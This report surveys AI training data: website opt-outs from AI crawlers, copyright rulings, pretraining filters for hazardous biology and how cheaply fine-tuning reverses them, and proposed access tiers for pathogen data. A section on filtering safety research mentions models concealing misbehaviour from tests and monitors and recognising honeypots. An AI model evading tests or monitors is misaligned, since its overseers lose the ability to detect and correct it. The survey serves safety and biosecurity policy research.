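The Data Provenance Initiative, a group that studies where training data comes from, audited 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). In April 2023, hardly any restricted AI crawlers through robots.txt. A year later, according to *terms.txt* (2026), these restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens in the corpora built from these domains, and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained domains. The audit also found that many sites' terms of service did not match their robots.txt files.

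Blocking has since become common among popular sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the top million websites in August and September 2025. Of these, 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, 9.5% CCBot, 9.1% ClaudeBot and 8.9% Google-Extended. The share that blocked Google's ordinary search crawler had stayed stable since 2023, so owners were singling out AI crawlers.

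Most websites do not opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked more than 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and found that 1.3% opted out, ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular German sites opted out more often, with 31.3% of the 131 that ranked in the top 10,000 doing so.

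Default software settings produced 78% of the refusals in the Czech Republic and 71% of those in Slovakia. Shoptet, for example, which runs online shops for its customers, adds a line against AI training unless the shop owner changes the setting. Across the companies that Lawenda studied, refusals that were on by default covered 60% to 95% of a company's sites, while those that owners had to switch on covered at most 2.1%.

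These defaults make a data cartel slightly more realistic, because a few hosting companies could close far more sites than a campaign aimed at individual owners. Shoptet seems to have done this with one software update, since the line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026. But shops' product pages are probably not the text that AI developers would miss most, and Shoptet could reverse the setting just as quickly.

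The true number of refusals is higher than these counts. Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which usually has no record of a site that blocks its crawler. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, 4.30% of reachable sites refused, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Neither figure includes network-level blocks. Refusals are even harder to count for images, because owners may state them in a watermark, a copyright notice or the image file itself. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) checked several of these places in one large dataset of images and captions and found very little overlap between the refusals in each.

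### What models lose without the refused sites

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites that blocked any of the main AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on 100 billion tokens of the full corpus and the other on 100 billion tokens of the reduced one.

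The model trained without the sites that refused AI crawlers averaged 42.8% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%. Also removing 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens, gave a score of 42.6%. These differences are small enough to be noise.

This is partly because other sites republish the same material. Passages of roughly 50 words that matched New York Times articles were still about three quarters as common in the reduced corpus as in the full one. A newspaper that blocks crawlers from its own site therefore removes only some copies of its work.

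The tests may also have been too hard to reveal a difference. Both models scored 32.0% on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would give about 25%, and about 20% on a five-option test of common sense, no better than chance. Because both models trained on the same number of tokens, the experiment measured the value of the refused sites' content but not the effect of having less text overall. That effect is probably tiny. Under the re-estimated formula in the earlier scaling example, cutting 10 trillion tokens by 8% raises the loss by about 0.001, compared with 0.048 for a 90% cut.

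Medicine was the main exception. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the sites that refuse crawlers, and trained it on another 100 billion. When they added back pages from the large medical sites among them, the model's score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on questions about public health and science. A shorter run showed no clear gain. The model trained on the full corpus also did better on facts from tables and lists, and on questions written to mislead it.

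These results fit the earlier distinction between general and specialised data, since a few large publishers hold much of the best medical writing. They also suggest that blocking crawlers could do harm by making models less reliable on health without making them noticeably weaker elsewhere.

Developers can honor these refusals when they train a full-scale model. The open Swiss project *Apertus* (2025) applied recent blocks to old copies of the web, so if a site blocked crawlers in 2024, the project also removed that site's pages from copies made years earlier. Old copies usually let a developer keep using pages from sites that have since closed, and *Apertus* gave up that advantage voluntarily.

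A much stricter rule would allow training only on text whose owners had given permission or whose copyright had expired. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of such text and two models trained on it. The collection contains somewhat under 2 trillion tokens before cleaning, so a developer limited to it might fall months or even years behind, like the restricted developer in the scaling example. A large company would probably do better, since it could buy licences and use data from its own customers.

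A developer can lose much of its training material with only a modest effect on a model's performance at a narrow task. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on 2,657 articles with one fine-tuned on only the 1,431 that had permissive licences. Using the smaller set lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points (plausible range 0.3 to 2.1).

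### Court rulings and licence prices

US courts have not settled whether a company needs permission to train on copyrighted work. The dispute is about fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Fair use depends largely on whether the new use has a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that it was fair use for Anthropic to train on books and to scan printed books it had bought. He did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of millions of books from pirate sites. Lee (2025), in *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training*, called the decision good news for the industry because it showed companies how to train legally. If other courts follow the ruling, a developer may need to buy only one copy of each book, and copyright would hardly restrict the supply of text.

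Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), this comes to about $3,000 per work before fees, which implies roughly half a million works. The settlement covers only past conduct, so the price per work is weak evidence of what a licence to train would cost.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta in a similar case. He limited the decision to the thirteen authors who had sued and wrote that such copying would often be illegal, so companies would generally need to pay.

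On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, and it ruled against the developer. It decided that ROSS Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, had no right to train its search tool on summaries written by editors at Westlaw, a rival service. The tool only found passages in existing court opinions. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes that the decision therefore does not settle whether the same rule applies to chatbots, which write new text.

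The ruling may still affect what developers pay. The court counted harm to a growing market for licensing the summaries as training data, even though their owner had not licensed them to anyone else. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) contrasts this with the two California decisions. Chhabria thought the argument circular because an owner loses a licence fee only if the developer needed a licence, which is the question before the court. The law firm suggests that evidence about licence fees may matter only once a court has decided that the training served no new purpose.

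Companies have reached many licensing deals without waiting for the courts, but they rarely publish the prices. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Such deals often include the right to show articles in answers, so the price of the training rights alone is unclear. Small sites can expect far less. Techdirt, which has published more than 80,000 articles, doubts that they are worth much to a developer that trains on billions of items.

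A line in robots.txt can have legal consequences in Europe that it usually lacks in the United States. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone mine text they can lawfully read unless the owner has reserved that right, and for online material the reservation can be machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

It is not settled how a website owner must express a refusal to AI crawlers. Lawenda reports that the European Commission consulted on acceptable formats from December 2025 but had published no list by October 2026. A Dutch court found that a file naming only some AI crawlers was not enough. It is also unclear whether a hosting company's default setting counts as the owner's decision, and so whether most of the Czech and Slovak refusals are valid.

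### Costs to researchers, archives and small companies

Common Crawl's archive serves academics as well as AI companies. Researchers have used it to study misinformation and how the web has changed, and a site that blocks CCBot disappears from their data too. Many site owners may not intend this. In Lawenda's Slovak sample, 47 sites used a ready-made robots.txt from Cloudflare, which blocks CCBot along with other AI crawlers, and 46 of them were missing from the Common Crawl list.

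Blocking also skews the data that remains available. Lawenda cites a finding that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A dataset built from the sites that remain open will therefore contain too much misinformation. Blocking also limits the questions that can be used to test AI models. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of factual questions, cut its pool from 2,664 questions to 1,855 in one step because the sites that held the answers had restricted AI use.

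Restrictions aimed at AI companies also affect the Internet Archive, which preserves old versions of web pages. Reddit said it would block the archive's crawler because AI companies might be using the archive to get Reddit posts for free. Perault cites a report that The New York Times was removing its content from the archive. These losses may be permanent, because nobody can archive the original version of a page after it has changed or vanished.

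Techdirt also worries that such restrictions could affect software that reads websites aloud to blind people, since it too is an intermediary between the reader and the page. This concern applies less to robots.txt, because a screen reader works inside the user's own browser and does not identify itself as GPTBot. It applies more to network-level checks that require visitors to prove they are human, which can shut out people whose browsers behave unusually.

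Blocking AI crawlers can make a site harder to find. One manager asked why an AI service recommended obscure competitors but not the company's leading brand, and learned that the company had been blocking Common Crawl for years. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about three quarters of top news publishers had blocked AI crawlers. In the six weeks after a block, a publisher's weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to publishers that had not yet blocked crawlers or never did. Data from a panel of human readers showed a fall of similar size, but with much more uncertainty.

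That is surprisingly fast for an effect of blocking training crawlers, since existing models keep what they have learned. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the publishers less often, so fewer readers went directly to their sites. Publishers may also have chosen to block crawlers when they already expected trouble. Some had removed their blocks by the end of 2024.

Perault, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that restrictions protect the largest AI companies from competition, because a start-up cannot negotiate with thousands of publishers or pay for expensive licences. The firm has a financial interest in this argument, since it invests in AI start-ups that would profit from free data. The argument is still partly sound, because large companies can afford licences and also have corpora they collected before the restrictions. But a16z's remedy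 goes further than the problem requires. It wants site preferences to remain voluntary and opposes default refusals set by hosting companies. Ending those defaults would remove most of the refusals in the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

Techdirt, which has long supported an open internet, reaches a similar conclusion. It says it does not mind AI companies crawling its own articles if they do not overload its servers. It expects Google, Microsoft and Meta to buy access to the closed web while researchers and small businesses go without. This outcome might help people who want to govern AI, since a few large developers are easier to supervise than many small ones. But it would also give those companies more power, and buying access to data would not make their models safer.

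### The publishers' reply

Publishers answer that AI companies have ended the exchange that supported the open web. Search engines copied publishers' pages but sent them readers, who brought in advertising money and subscriptions. Cloudflare's chief executive has said that Google now crawls about 18 pages for every visitor it sends to a publisher, up from two a decade earlier. He put the figure at 1,500 for OpenAI and 60,000 for Anthropic. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it benefits when publishers are alarmed about them.

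The Pew Research Center, a more independent source, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. *terms.txt* reports that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15% when it did not. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and summaries may appear more often for questions with short answers.

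The loss of income is a strong argument for paying publishers. If writing for the open web stops being worthwhile, both readers and AI developers will have less of it to use. But most of the lost income seems to come from AI answers that replace visits to publishers' sites, and refusing to allow training does not stop those answers. Paying publishers when an assistant uses their articles would address the loss more directly, without blocking Common Crawl or the Internet Archive.

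### Attribution-based control

Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, propose a system that would pay owners each time their data helped produce an answer. They think AI is short of data because owners have good reason to keep it private. Anyone who buys a copy of a dataset can use it for anything or resell it, so hospitals, banks and laboratories keep most of their records to themselves.

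Attribution-based control requires an AI system to let data owners decide which of its predictions their data supports, and to let users decide which sources contribute to the answers they receive. An ordinary model allows neither, because training mixes everyone's data into the same parameters.

The simplest way to keep sources apart is to leave each owner's documents in a separate database and let the model search them. An owner can then withdraw by closing the database. Another approach is to train a separate section of the model on each owner's data and combine the sections when someone asks a question. Owners could train their sections on secure chips that keep the data encrypted outside the processor, so the AI company would never see it. Trask and Strahm want the US government to fund a programme to combine these techniques, as it funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

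They estimate that the world has digitised about 180 zettabytes of data, over a million times more than leading models train on. That figure is a poor guide to how much useful data there is, since it presumably includes vast amounts of video, duplicate files and machine logs. They also claim that the privacy technology would slow a system down only about as much as encryption slows ordinary websites. This may be true of secure chips, but it is much too optimistic for homomorphic encryption, which they also recommend. That method performs calculations on data while it is still encrypted, and is usually many times slower than working with unencrypted data.

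Attribution is also incomplete. Looking up a document leaves a clear record of its source. But a model built from separate sections still needs some shared parts to understand language and combine the results, and closing one owner's section does not remove what the shared parts learned from that owner's data.

The proposal would probably speed up AI development, because it aims to bring in medical, financial and scientific records that developers cannot get today. It could still help with governance in specialised fields, since the holder of a sensitive dataset could let approved users benefit from it and cut off anyone who misused it. That control ends once a developer has a copy of the raw data, because the developer can then train an ordinary model outside the system.

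## Removing dangerous material before training

A developer that already holds dangerous material can leave it out of the training corpus. This is called data filtering, and unlike an access limit, it needs no cooperation from the people who own or sell the data. Several teams have trained matching models with and without the material to measure how much ability a model loses in the relevant field, which the scaling formula cannot predict.

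Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material at all. After pretraining, developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the model. A cleverly worded prompt can sometimes bring it out, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away.

### How a filter works

The developer first defines the forbidden domain. This is difficult in biology, because much of virology is useful for making both vaccines and weapons. Researchers often use a public test called WMDP as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. Its questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, but the answers are not dangerous in themselves.

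Next, the developer collects examples of hazardous and harmless documents, labels them, and uses them to train a classifier, a small model that scores how hazardous a document looks. The developer then chooses a threshold, removes every document that scores above it, and trains the main model on the rest. Finally, the developer tests that model on the forbidden domain and the permitted ones. Among the permitted domains, neighbouring subjects such as ordinary biology matter most, because an overly broad filter damages the model's knowledge of them first.

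A filter with a low threshold removes nearly all the hazardous documents but also a lot of harmless science, and raising the threshold to keep that science lets more hazards through. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried several settings. Their simplest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 specialist words and phrases. In a test, it caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

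That keyword filter removed 9.36% of the documents in the last stage of training. When the team passed the flagged documents to a classifier and removed only those that scored above roughly 0.01 out of 1, the share removed fell to 4.96%. With a threshold of 0.5, it fell to 2.02%.

A low threshold reduces a model's overall performance only slightly, but the discarded text comes mostly from subjects close to the forbidden one, so biologists and doctors are the most likely to notice the damage.

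Poor labels can make a filter fail even when its classifier tests well. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had no labelled documents, so they asked language models to write harmful and harmless examples. A classifier that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's stronger models, did best on these examples. It was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the team used a much smaller classifier and tried adding the stronger one as a second check. A model trained on data filtered with both still scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained without a filter. The team suspects that real web pages differed too much from the invented examples. A classifier's test score is therefore weak evidence that a filter works, and developers have to train a model to find out.

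### Results in language models

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons using the small classifier alone. They trained the filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of examples, so only the content of the data differed. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless tests, including general chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly.

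This result is modest because the unfiltered model knew little about the subject, and two thirds of its advantage remained after filtering. Chen and colleagues also left open whether further training would restore the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran a more demanding experiment. They filtered weapons-related biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. WMDP's biology questions contain many clues to the right answers, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version of the test in which the model judged each of the four options separately.

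| | No filter | Keyword filter throughout | Keyword filter, plus a classifier in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Hazardous biology, options not shown | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

Without the answer options, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, though some of that may be skill at multiple-choice tests. The higher general average in the last column comes mostly from one reading test, so it is probably not a real benefit of filtering. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

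The same team also tried poisoning its own data with documents containing false information about the hazardous subjects. This gave no clear benefit over filtering. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely resembled biology helped them guess.

If a filter can only remove whole documents, and a long history of a city contains two sentences on treating cholera, the developer must keep those sentences or lose the entire history. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. The most effective version of their filter replaced each medical token with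 a blank marker that the model never had to predict.

The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size. In the earlier scaling example, removing nine tenths of the entire corpus was equivalent to a reduction by a factor of only 15, so a narrow filter can weaken a model far more on its subject than a huge general cut does overall.

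The figure of 7,000 overstates the method's effectiveness, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, because their filter directly stops the model from being trained to predict medical words. They therefore also tested the largest models on exams and open-ended questions. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and performed about the same in other subjects. Its answers to common health questions were often incoherent or false.

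Small labelling errors weakened the filter considerably. If the model was large enough, a lower threshold for removing text could make up for a poor classifier, but it also made the model somewhat worse at everything else. Labelling errors could be a serious problem for the most advanced models. The experiment's labels came from models far more capable than the ones being trained, but a developer building the world's strongest model has no stronger model to label its data. Medicine may also be easier to recognise than a dangerous technique that appears in a few obscure papers.

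Removing a subject from the training data can make it easier to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests about it. After Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions, probably because it only had to distinguish unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones. The document-filtered model learned the task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

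### Supplying the missing text during use

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use the missing material when it appeared in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Filtering therefore gives little protection when a model can find the dangerous material by searching the web.

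The test was easy in one respect, because the team designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract. The result shows that filtered models can still find answers in text about the subject, but a long technical project would require them to combine many sources and notice mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with the same search tool could find the page without the model. That is more reassuring about single facts than about complex work, where a model may help mainly by explaining and connecting what the person has found.

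Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, can help here. Models trained this way resisted answering even when given the abstract. Used alone, the method quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood being both trained further on hazardous papers and supplied with relevant text.

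A company that keeps its model private could use this weakness to its advantage by giving everyone a filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a library of sensitive papers. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest giving the public a filtered model and approved users a fully capable one. Restricting access to the library would not work with open-weight models, because their developers do not control what users connect to them.

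### Further training on the missing text

Further training on the missing material is the more permanent way to undo a filter. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted this much better than models with other safeguards. They withstood about 300 million tokens of papers on hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had.

This is still a small amount of training. A later study estimated that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to start such training could easily continue it, and they expect that getting good data would be harder. The WMDP paper reports that its tests and document collections cost more than $200,000. That cost would deter some people, but only until somebody shared a finished collection.

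Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). It examined models that learn from proteins instead of human language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers can write as a string of letters. The models learn by filling in hidden letters, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein.

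The team trained five sizes of the widely used ESM-2 model, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full corpus held 49.5 million protein sequences. The team then made four filtered versions of it, each removing everything the previous version had removed, plus more.

| Excluded from training | Sequences removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.113% |
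| Virus families that infect animals, plants and other complex life | 130,503 | 0.264% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.878% |
| All viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The researchers tested the models on 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 31 of them on viral proteins. Each set records the effects of many different mutations on one protein. Each model ranks the mutations by predicted effect, and a rank correlation measures how closely its ranking matches the laboratory's. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

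At 3 billion parameters, excluding all viruses from the training data lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 and hardly changed predictions for non-viral proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models gained 36% as much accuracy on viral mutations as the unfiltered ones (plausible range 13% to 60%), and 99% as much on non-viral mutations. The loss on viral mutations was statistically clear only at the two largest sizes.

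The fall in correlation varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, which include HIV, account for more than half of the average fall, although only six of the 31 sets concern them. Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a loss only for this family. For the influenza family, which had nine sets, the correlation fell by just 0.018. The unfiltered models predicted retroviral sequences best, so they may have had less skill to lose on other families. ESM-2 models are relatively weak on viral proteins in general, and a better design might lose more from filtering.

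Other tests gave similar results. Models trained without viral data were worse at filling in hidden amino acids in viral proteins, and the larger ones were also worse at predicting which parts of a folded protein touch. Their performance on non-viral proteins stayed about the same or improved slightly. A narrow filter had much of the effect of a broad one. In models with 650 million parameters, the broad filter removed 42 times as many sequences but did only about 1.6 times as much damage to viral predictions.

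The researchers then trained the filtered models on the viral sequences they had left out, which restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing time cost at most about 80 US dollars, even for the largest model. This training slightly reduced accuracy on non-viral proteins, but by much less than it raised accuracy on viral ones.

Someone who has both the model and the missing sequences can reverse the filter for the price of a textbook, so the filter's protection depends mainly on whether the sequences are available. The cost estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing them. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant data is public, but note that it may not be reasonable for other kinds of data.

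The cost of restoration rose with model size, and the researchers suggest that it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But a hundredfold increase would bring it to only about $8,000. The evidence on this trend also conflicts. As model size increased, restoration took a growing share of the original training data in the protein models but a shrinking share in Rathi and Radford's language models.

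Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to their models or to the data. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the training data, predictions became worse mainly for those families, so the models had evidently learned each family largely from its own sequences. Someone without those sequences could not easily make up for them with data on other viruses. This gives some support to data controls such as Biosecurity Data Levels, which would restrict the most dangerous pathogen data at its source.

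The models' viral predictions depend only partly on viral data. Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had left in place, closed part of the gap in those predictions, though an unfiltered model with the same training still did better. The study trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and it did not test whether a model could help someone cause harm.

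### Filters in released models

Developers of biological models already use this safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model, contains about nine trillion letters of DNA but excludes the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The omission made it substantially worse at predicting viral mutations but had little effect on its other predictions.

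Both models are available to download, so their developers cannot stop others from training them further. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a study in which researchers trained Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses. The resulting model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost ability the added training restored.

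Evo 2's filter may also have removed less than its developers intended. Scale AI, working with several universities and safety groups, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model and that common techniques can recover it. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes filtering as something that slows or deters misuse without blocking it, and warns that language models can now help people remove such safeguards. People may therefore no longer need programming skill to retrain a biological model.

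Filtering is also common in general language models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) describes it as widely adopted among open-weight models, for legal as well as safety reasons. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said that they filter harmful content from pretraining data. But when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025, they found that no company had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the filtering is.

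### The dispute over AI safety writing

Some researchers also want to use filtering to reduce the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions and conceal this during tests. Much of the research on testing and monitoring AI systems is on the public web, including ideas about how a model might avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage, as well as documents that encourage such behaviour. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to information about honeypots (tests that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved), but neither group tested removing the material it named.

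Supporters want to remove writing about how to evade tests because a person who had read it would be much better at evading them, and a model probably would be too. Filtering might matter most while models are roughly as capable as people and could still fail to hide their behaviour. Supporters also think a model's ability to look up the removed material is less of a problem here than it is with weapons. Developers can run tests without web access, and a model that first reads about evasion during use may reason about it in writing, where a monitor could catch it.

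The main objection is that developers want models to help with safety research, and a model trained without material on deceptive AI or how people test for it would be poor at helping to design new tests. Supporters reply that developers could add the material back in post-training for the models that do this work. That would preserve much of the benefit of removing it, but the models with this knowledge would be the ones helping to design the safeguards, where misuse could do the most damage.

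One proposal is to let authors use robots.txt or canary tokens to mark posts that developers should exclude from training data. Developers can ignore these marks as easily as other opt-out requests, and authors who trust the marks might publish ideas that they would otherwise have kept private. Supporters acknowledge this risk and recommend the marks only for posts that an author would have published anyway.

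O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies. This distinction may help settle part of the dispute. Their filter worked on scientific facts, but other teams found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into harmful behaviour, even after safety training. If the distinction holds, removing every discussion of misbehaving AI would not make a model honest, because novels, histories and news reports are full of deception too.

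The details of a particular test are much easier to filter out. Excluding them would do little harm to safety research, since researchers can put them in the prompt when a model needs them. But a capable model could still work out that it is being tested because the situation looks artificial.

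## Locking up dangerous datasets at the source

Filtering a training corpus gives little lasting protection if anyone can download the missing data and train the model on it later. Some biologists and lawyers therefore want to control a small class of pathogen data from the moment a laboratory produces it. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) ask governments and research funders to impose such controls. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) work out the technical details, sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) with stricter access conditions at each higher level.

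More than 100 researchers have endorsed a statement that is earlier and more general than this framework. It followed a 2025 conference held 50 years after the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, and it called for data controls among other ways to keep AI from helping people make bioweapons. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* exaggerated support for the framework by reporting that these researchers had endorsed the framework itself.

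### The five levels

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main conditions of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything the other levels do not cover | None, though the holder may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Proof of identity and a hardware key |
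| BDL-3 | How easily viruses from families that infect humans spread, how ill they make people, and how they resist immunity or treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure facility |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families likely to cause human pandemics worse than the known natural strains | Screening in advance, inside a secure facility with the strictest identity checks |

A dataset's level depends on what a model could learn from it, so two datasets about the same virus can have different levels. The virus's genome is sequence data and belongs in BDL-1. Measurements of how its mutations affect its spread are functional data, because they record what a sequence does, and belong in BDL-3 or BDL-4. The name resembles that of the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling live germs, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

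The rules would cover only newly created data. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, thinks removing infectious-disease data that is already public would probably be futile and could harm the health systems that rely on it. She expects controls to work better on future datasets, because laboratories have not yet generated most of the data that future biological models will need.

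Most biological data would stay in BDL-0, but BDL-1 alone could cover almost every new virus genome that virologists sequence, including those of crop and livestock viruses. The exceptions are viruses that infect bacteria or similar microbes.

The definitions are also vague. Each of the top four levels covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the same phrase in existing US rules on risky experiments because it leaves too much to the judgement of local committees. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write objective rules that specify the virus families, the properties measured and the quantity of data. Until those rules exist, it is hard to say how many datasets the framework would restrict.

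### One dataset's path through the system

Suppose a university laboratory plans to measure how mutations in a human virus affect how well vaccines protect people. The results would help vaccine makers, but they would also be data on immune evasion, so they would fall under BDL-3.

Before collecting any data, the lead scientist classifies it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. A university or regional committee then reviews that decision within a guaranteed time. The Board reviews a few especially worrying types of experiment. If the committee confirms that the data is BDL-3, the laboratory puts its results in a trusted research environment, a secured computing facility where approved users analyse data without taking copies away.

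A researcher at another university now wants to train a model on these results to predict which vaccines will keep working. She proves her identity, and her university signs an agreement that limits her to public-interest work. She may also have to take a biosecurity course. Because the data is in BDL-3, she also needs approval for this specific project.

Once approved, she logs in with a hardware key, a physical device that is harder to steal remotely than a password. Software monitors for unusual behaviour, such as a login from an unexpected country or a sudden jump in how much data she requests. She sends her program to the facility, which runs it on the data. A reviewer checks the results before releasing them and withholds anything that resembles a dangerous sequence or a laboratory protocol.

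Either scientist can appeal to an independent body. The laboratory might argue that its data belongs at a lower level, and the second researcher might challenge a refusal.

These checks mostly apply to people who use the data later. The laboratory's computers hold the first copy, and a leak from them would make the later safeguards useless. Logs and watermarks (hidden marks in the data) might show where a leak came from, but they cannot undo it.

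### Trusted research environments and large training runs

OpenSAFELY, which researchers use to study the health records of patients in England, shows how such a facility works. A researcher writes a program and tries it out on made-up records in the same format as the real ones. OpenSAFELY then runs the program on the real records, which the researcher never sees, and adds the run to a public log. Staff check that nobody could identify a patient from the resulting tables and charts.

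Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenSAFELY and similar facilities as evidence that this approach works at scale, but they acknowledge that none of them involved large AI training runs. Statistical analysis of health records needs far less computing power than training a large biological model. A facility for pathogen data would need many AI chips on machines cut off from the internet, and they suggest building special clusters or working with the big cloud companies.

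Checking the output is the harder problem. A person can read a table of averages and see whether it reveals anything dangerous, but nobody can check a model's parameters this way. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and one trained on dangerous data may be more dangerous than the data itself. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from exporting the parameters of models trained on high-hazard material.

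The researcher in the example could finish her vaccine model but be unable to publish it. Other scientists might be able to query it through the facility, but they could not run it on their own machines or adapt it. That would be a large change for a field that usually releases its models. The restriction seems unavoidable, since anyone with the model could use what it had learned without the data.

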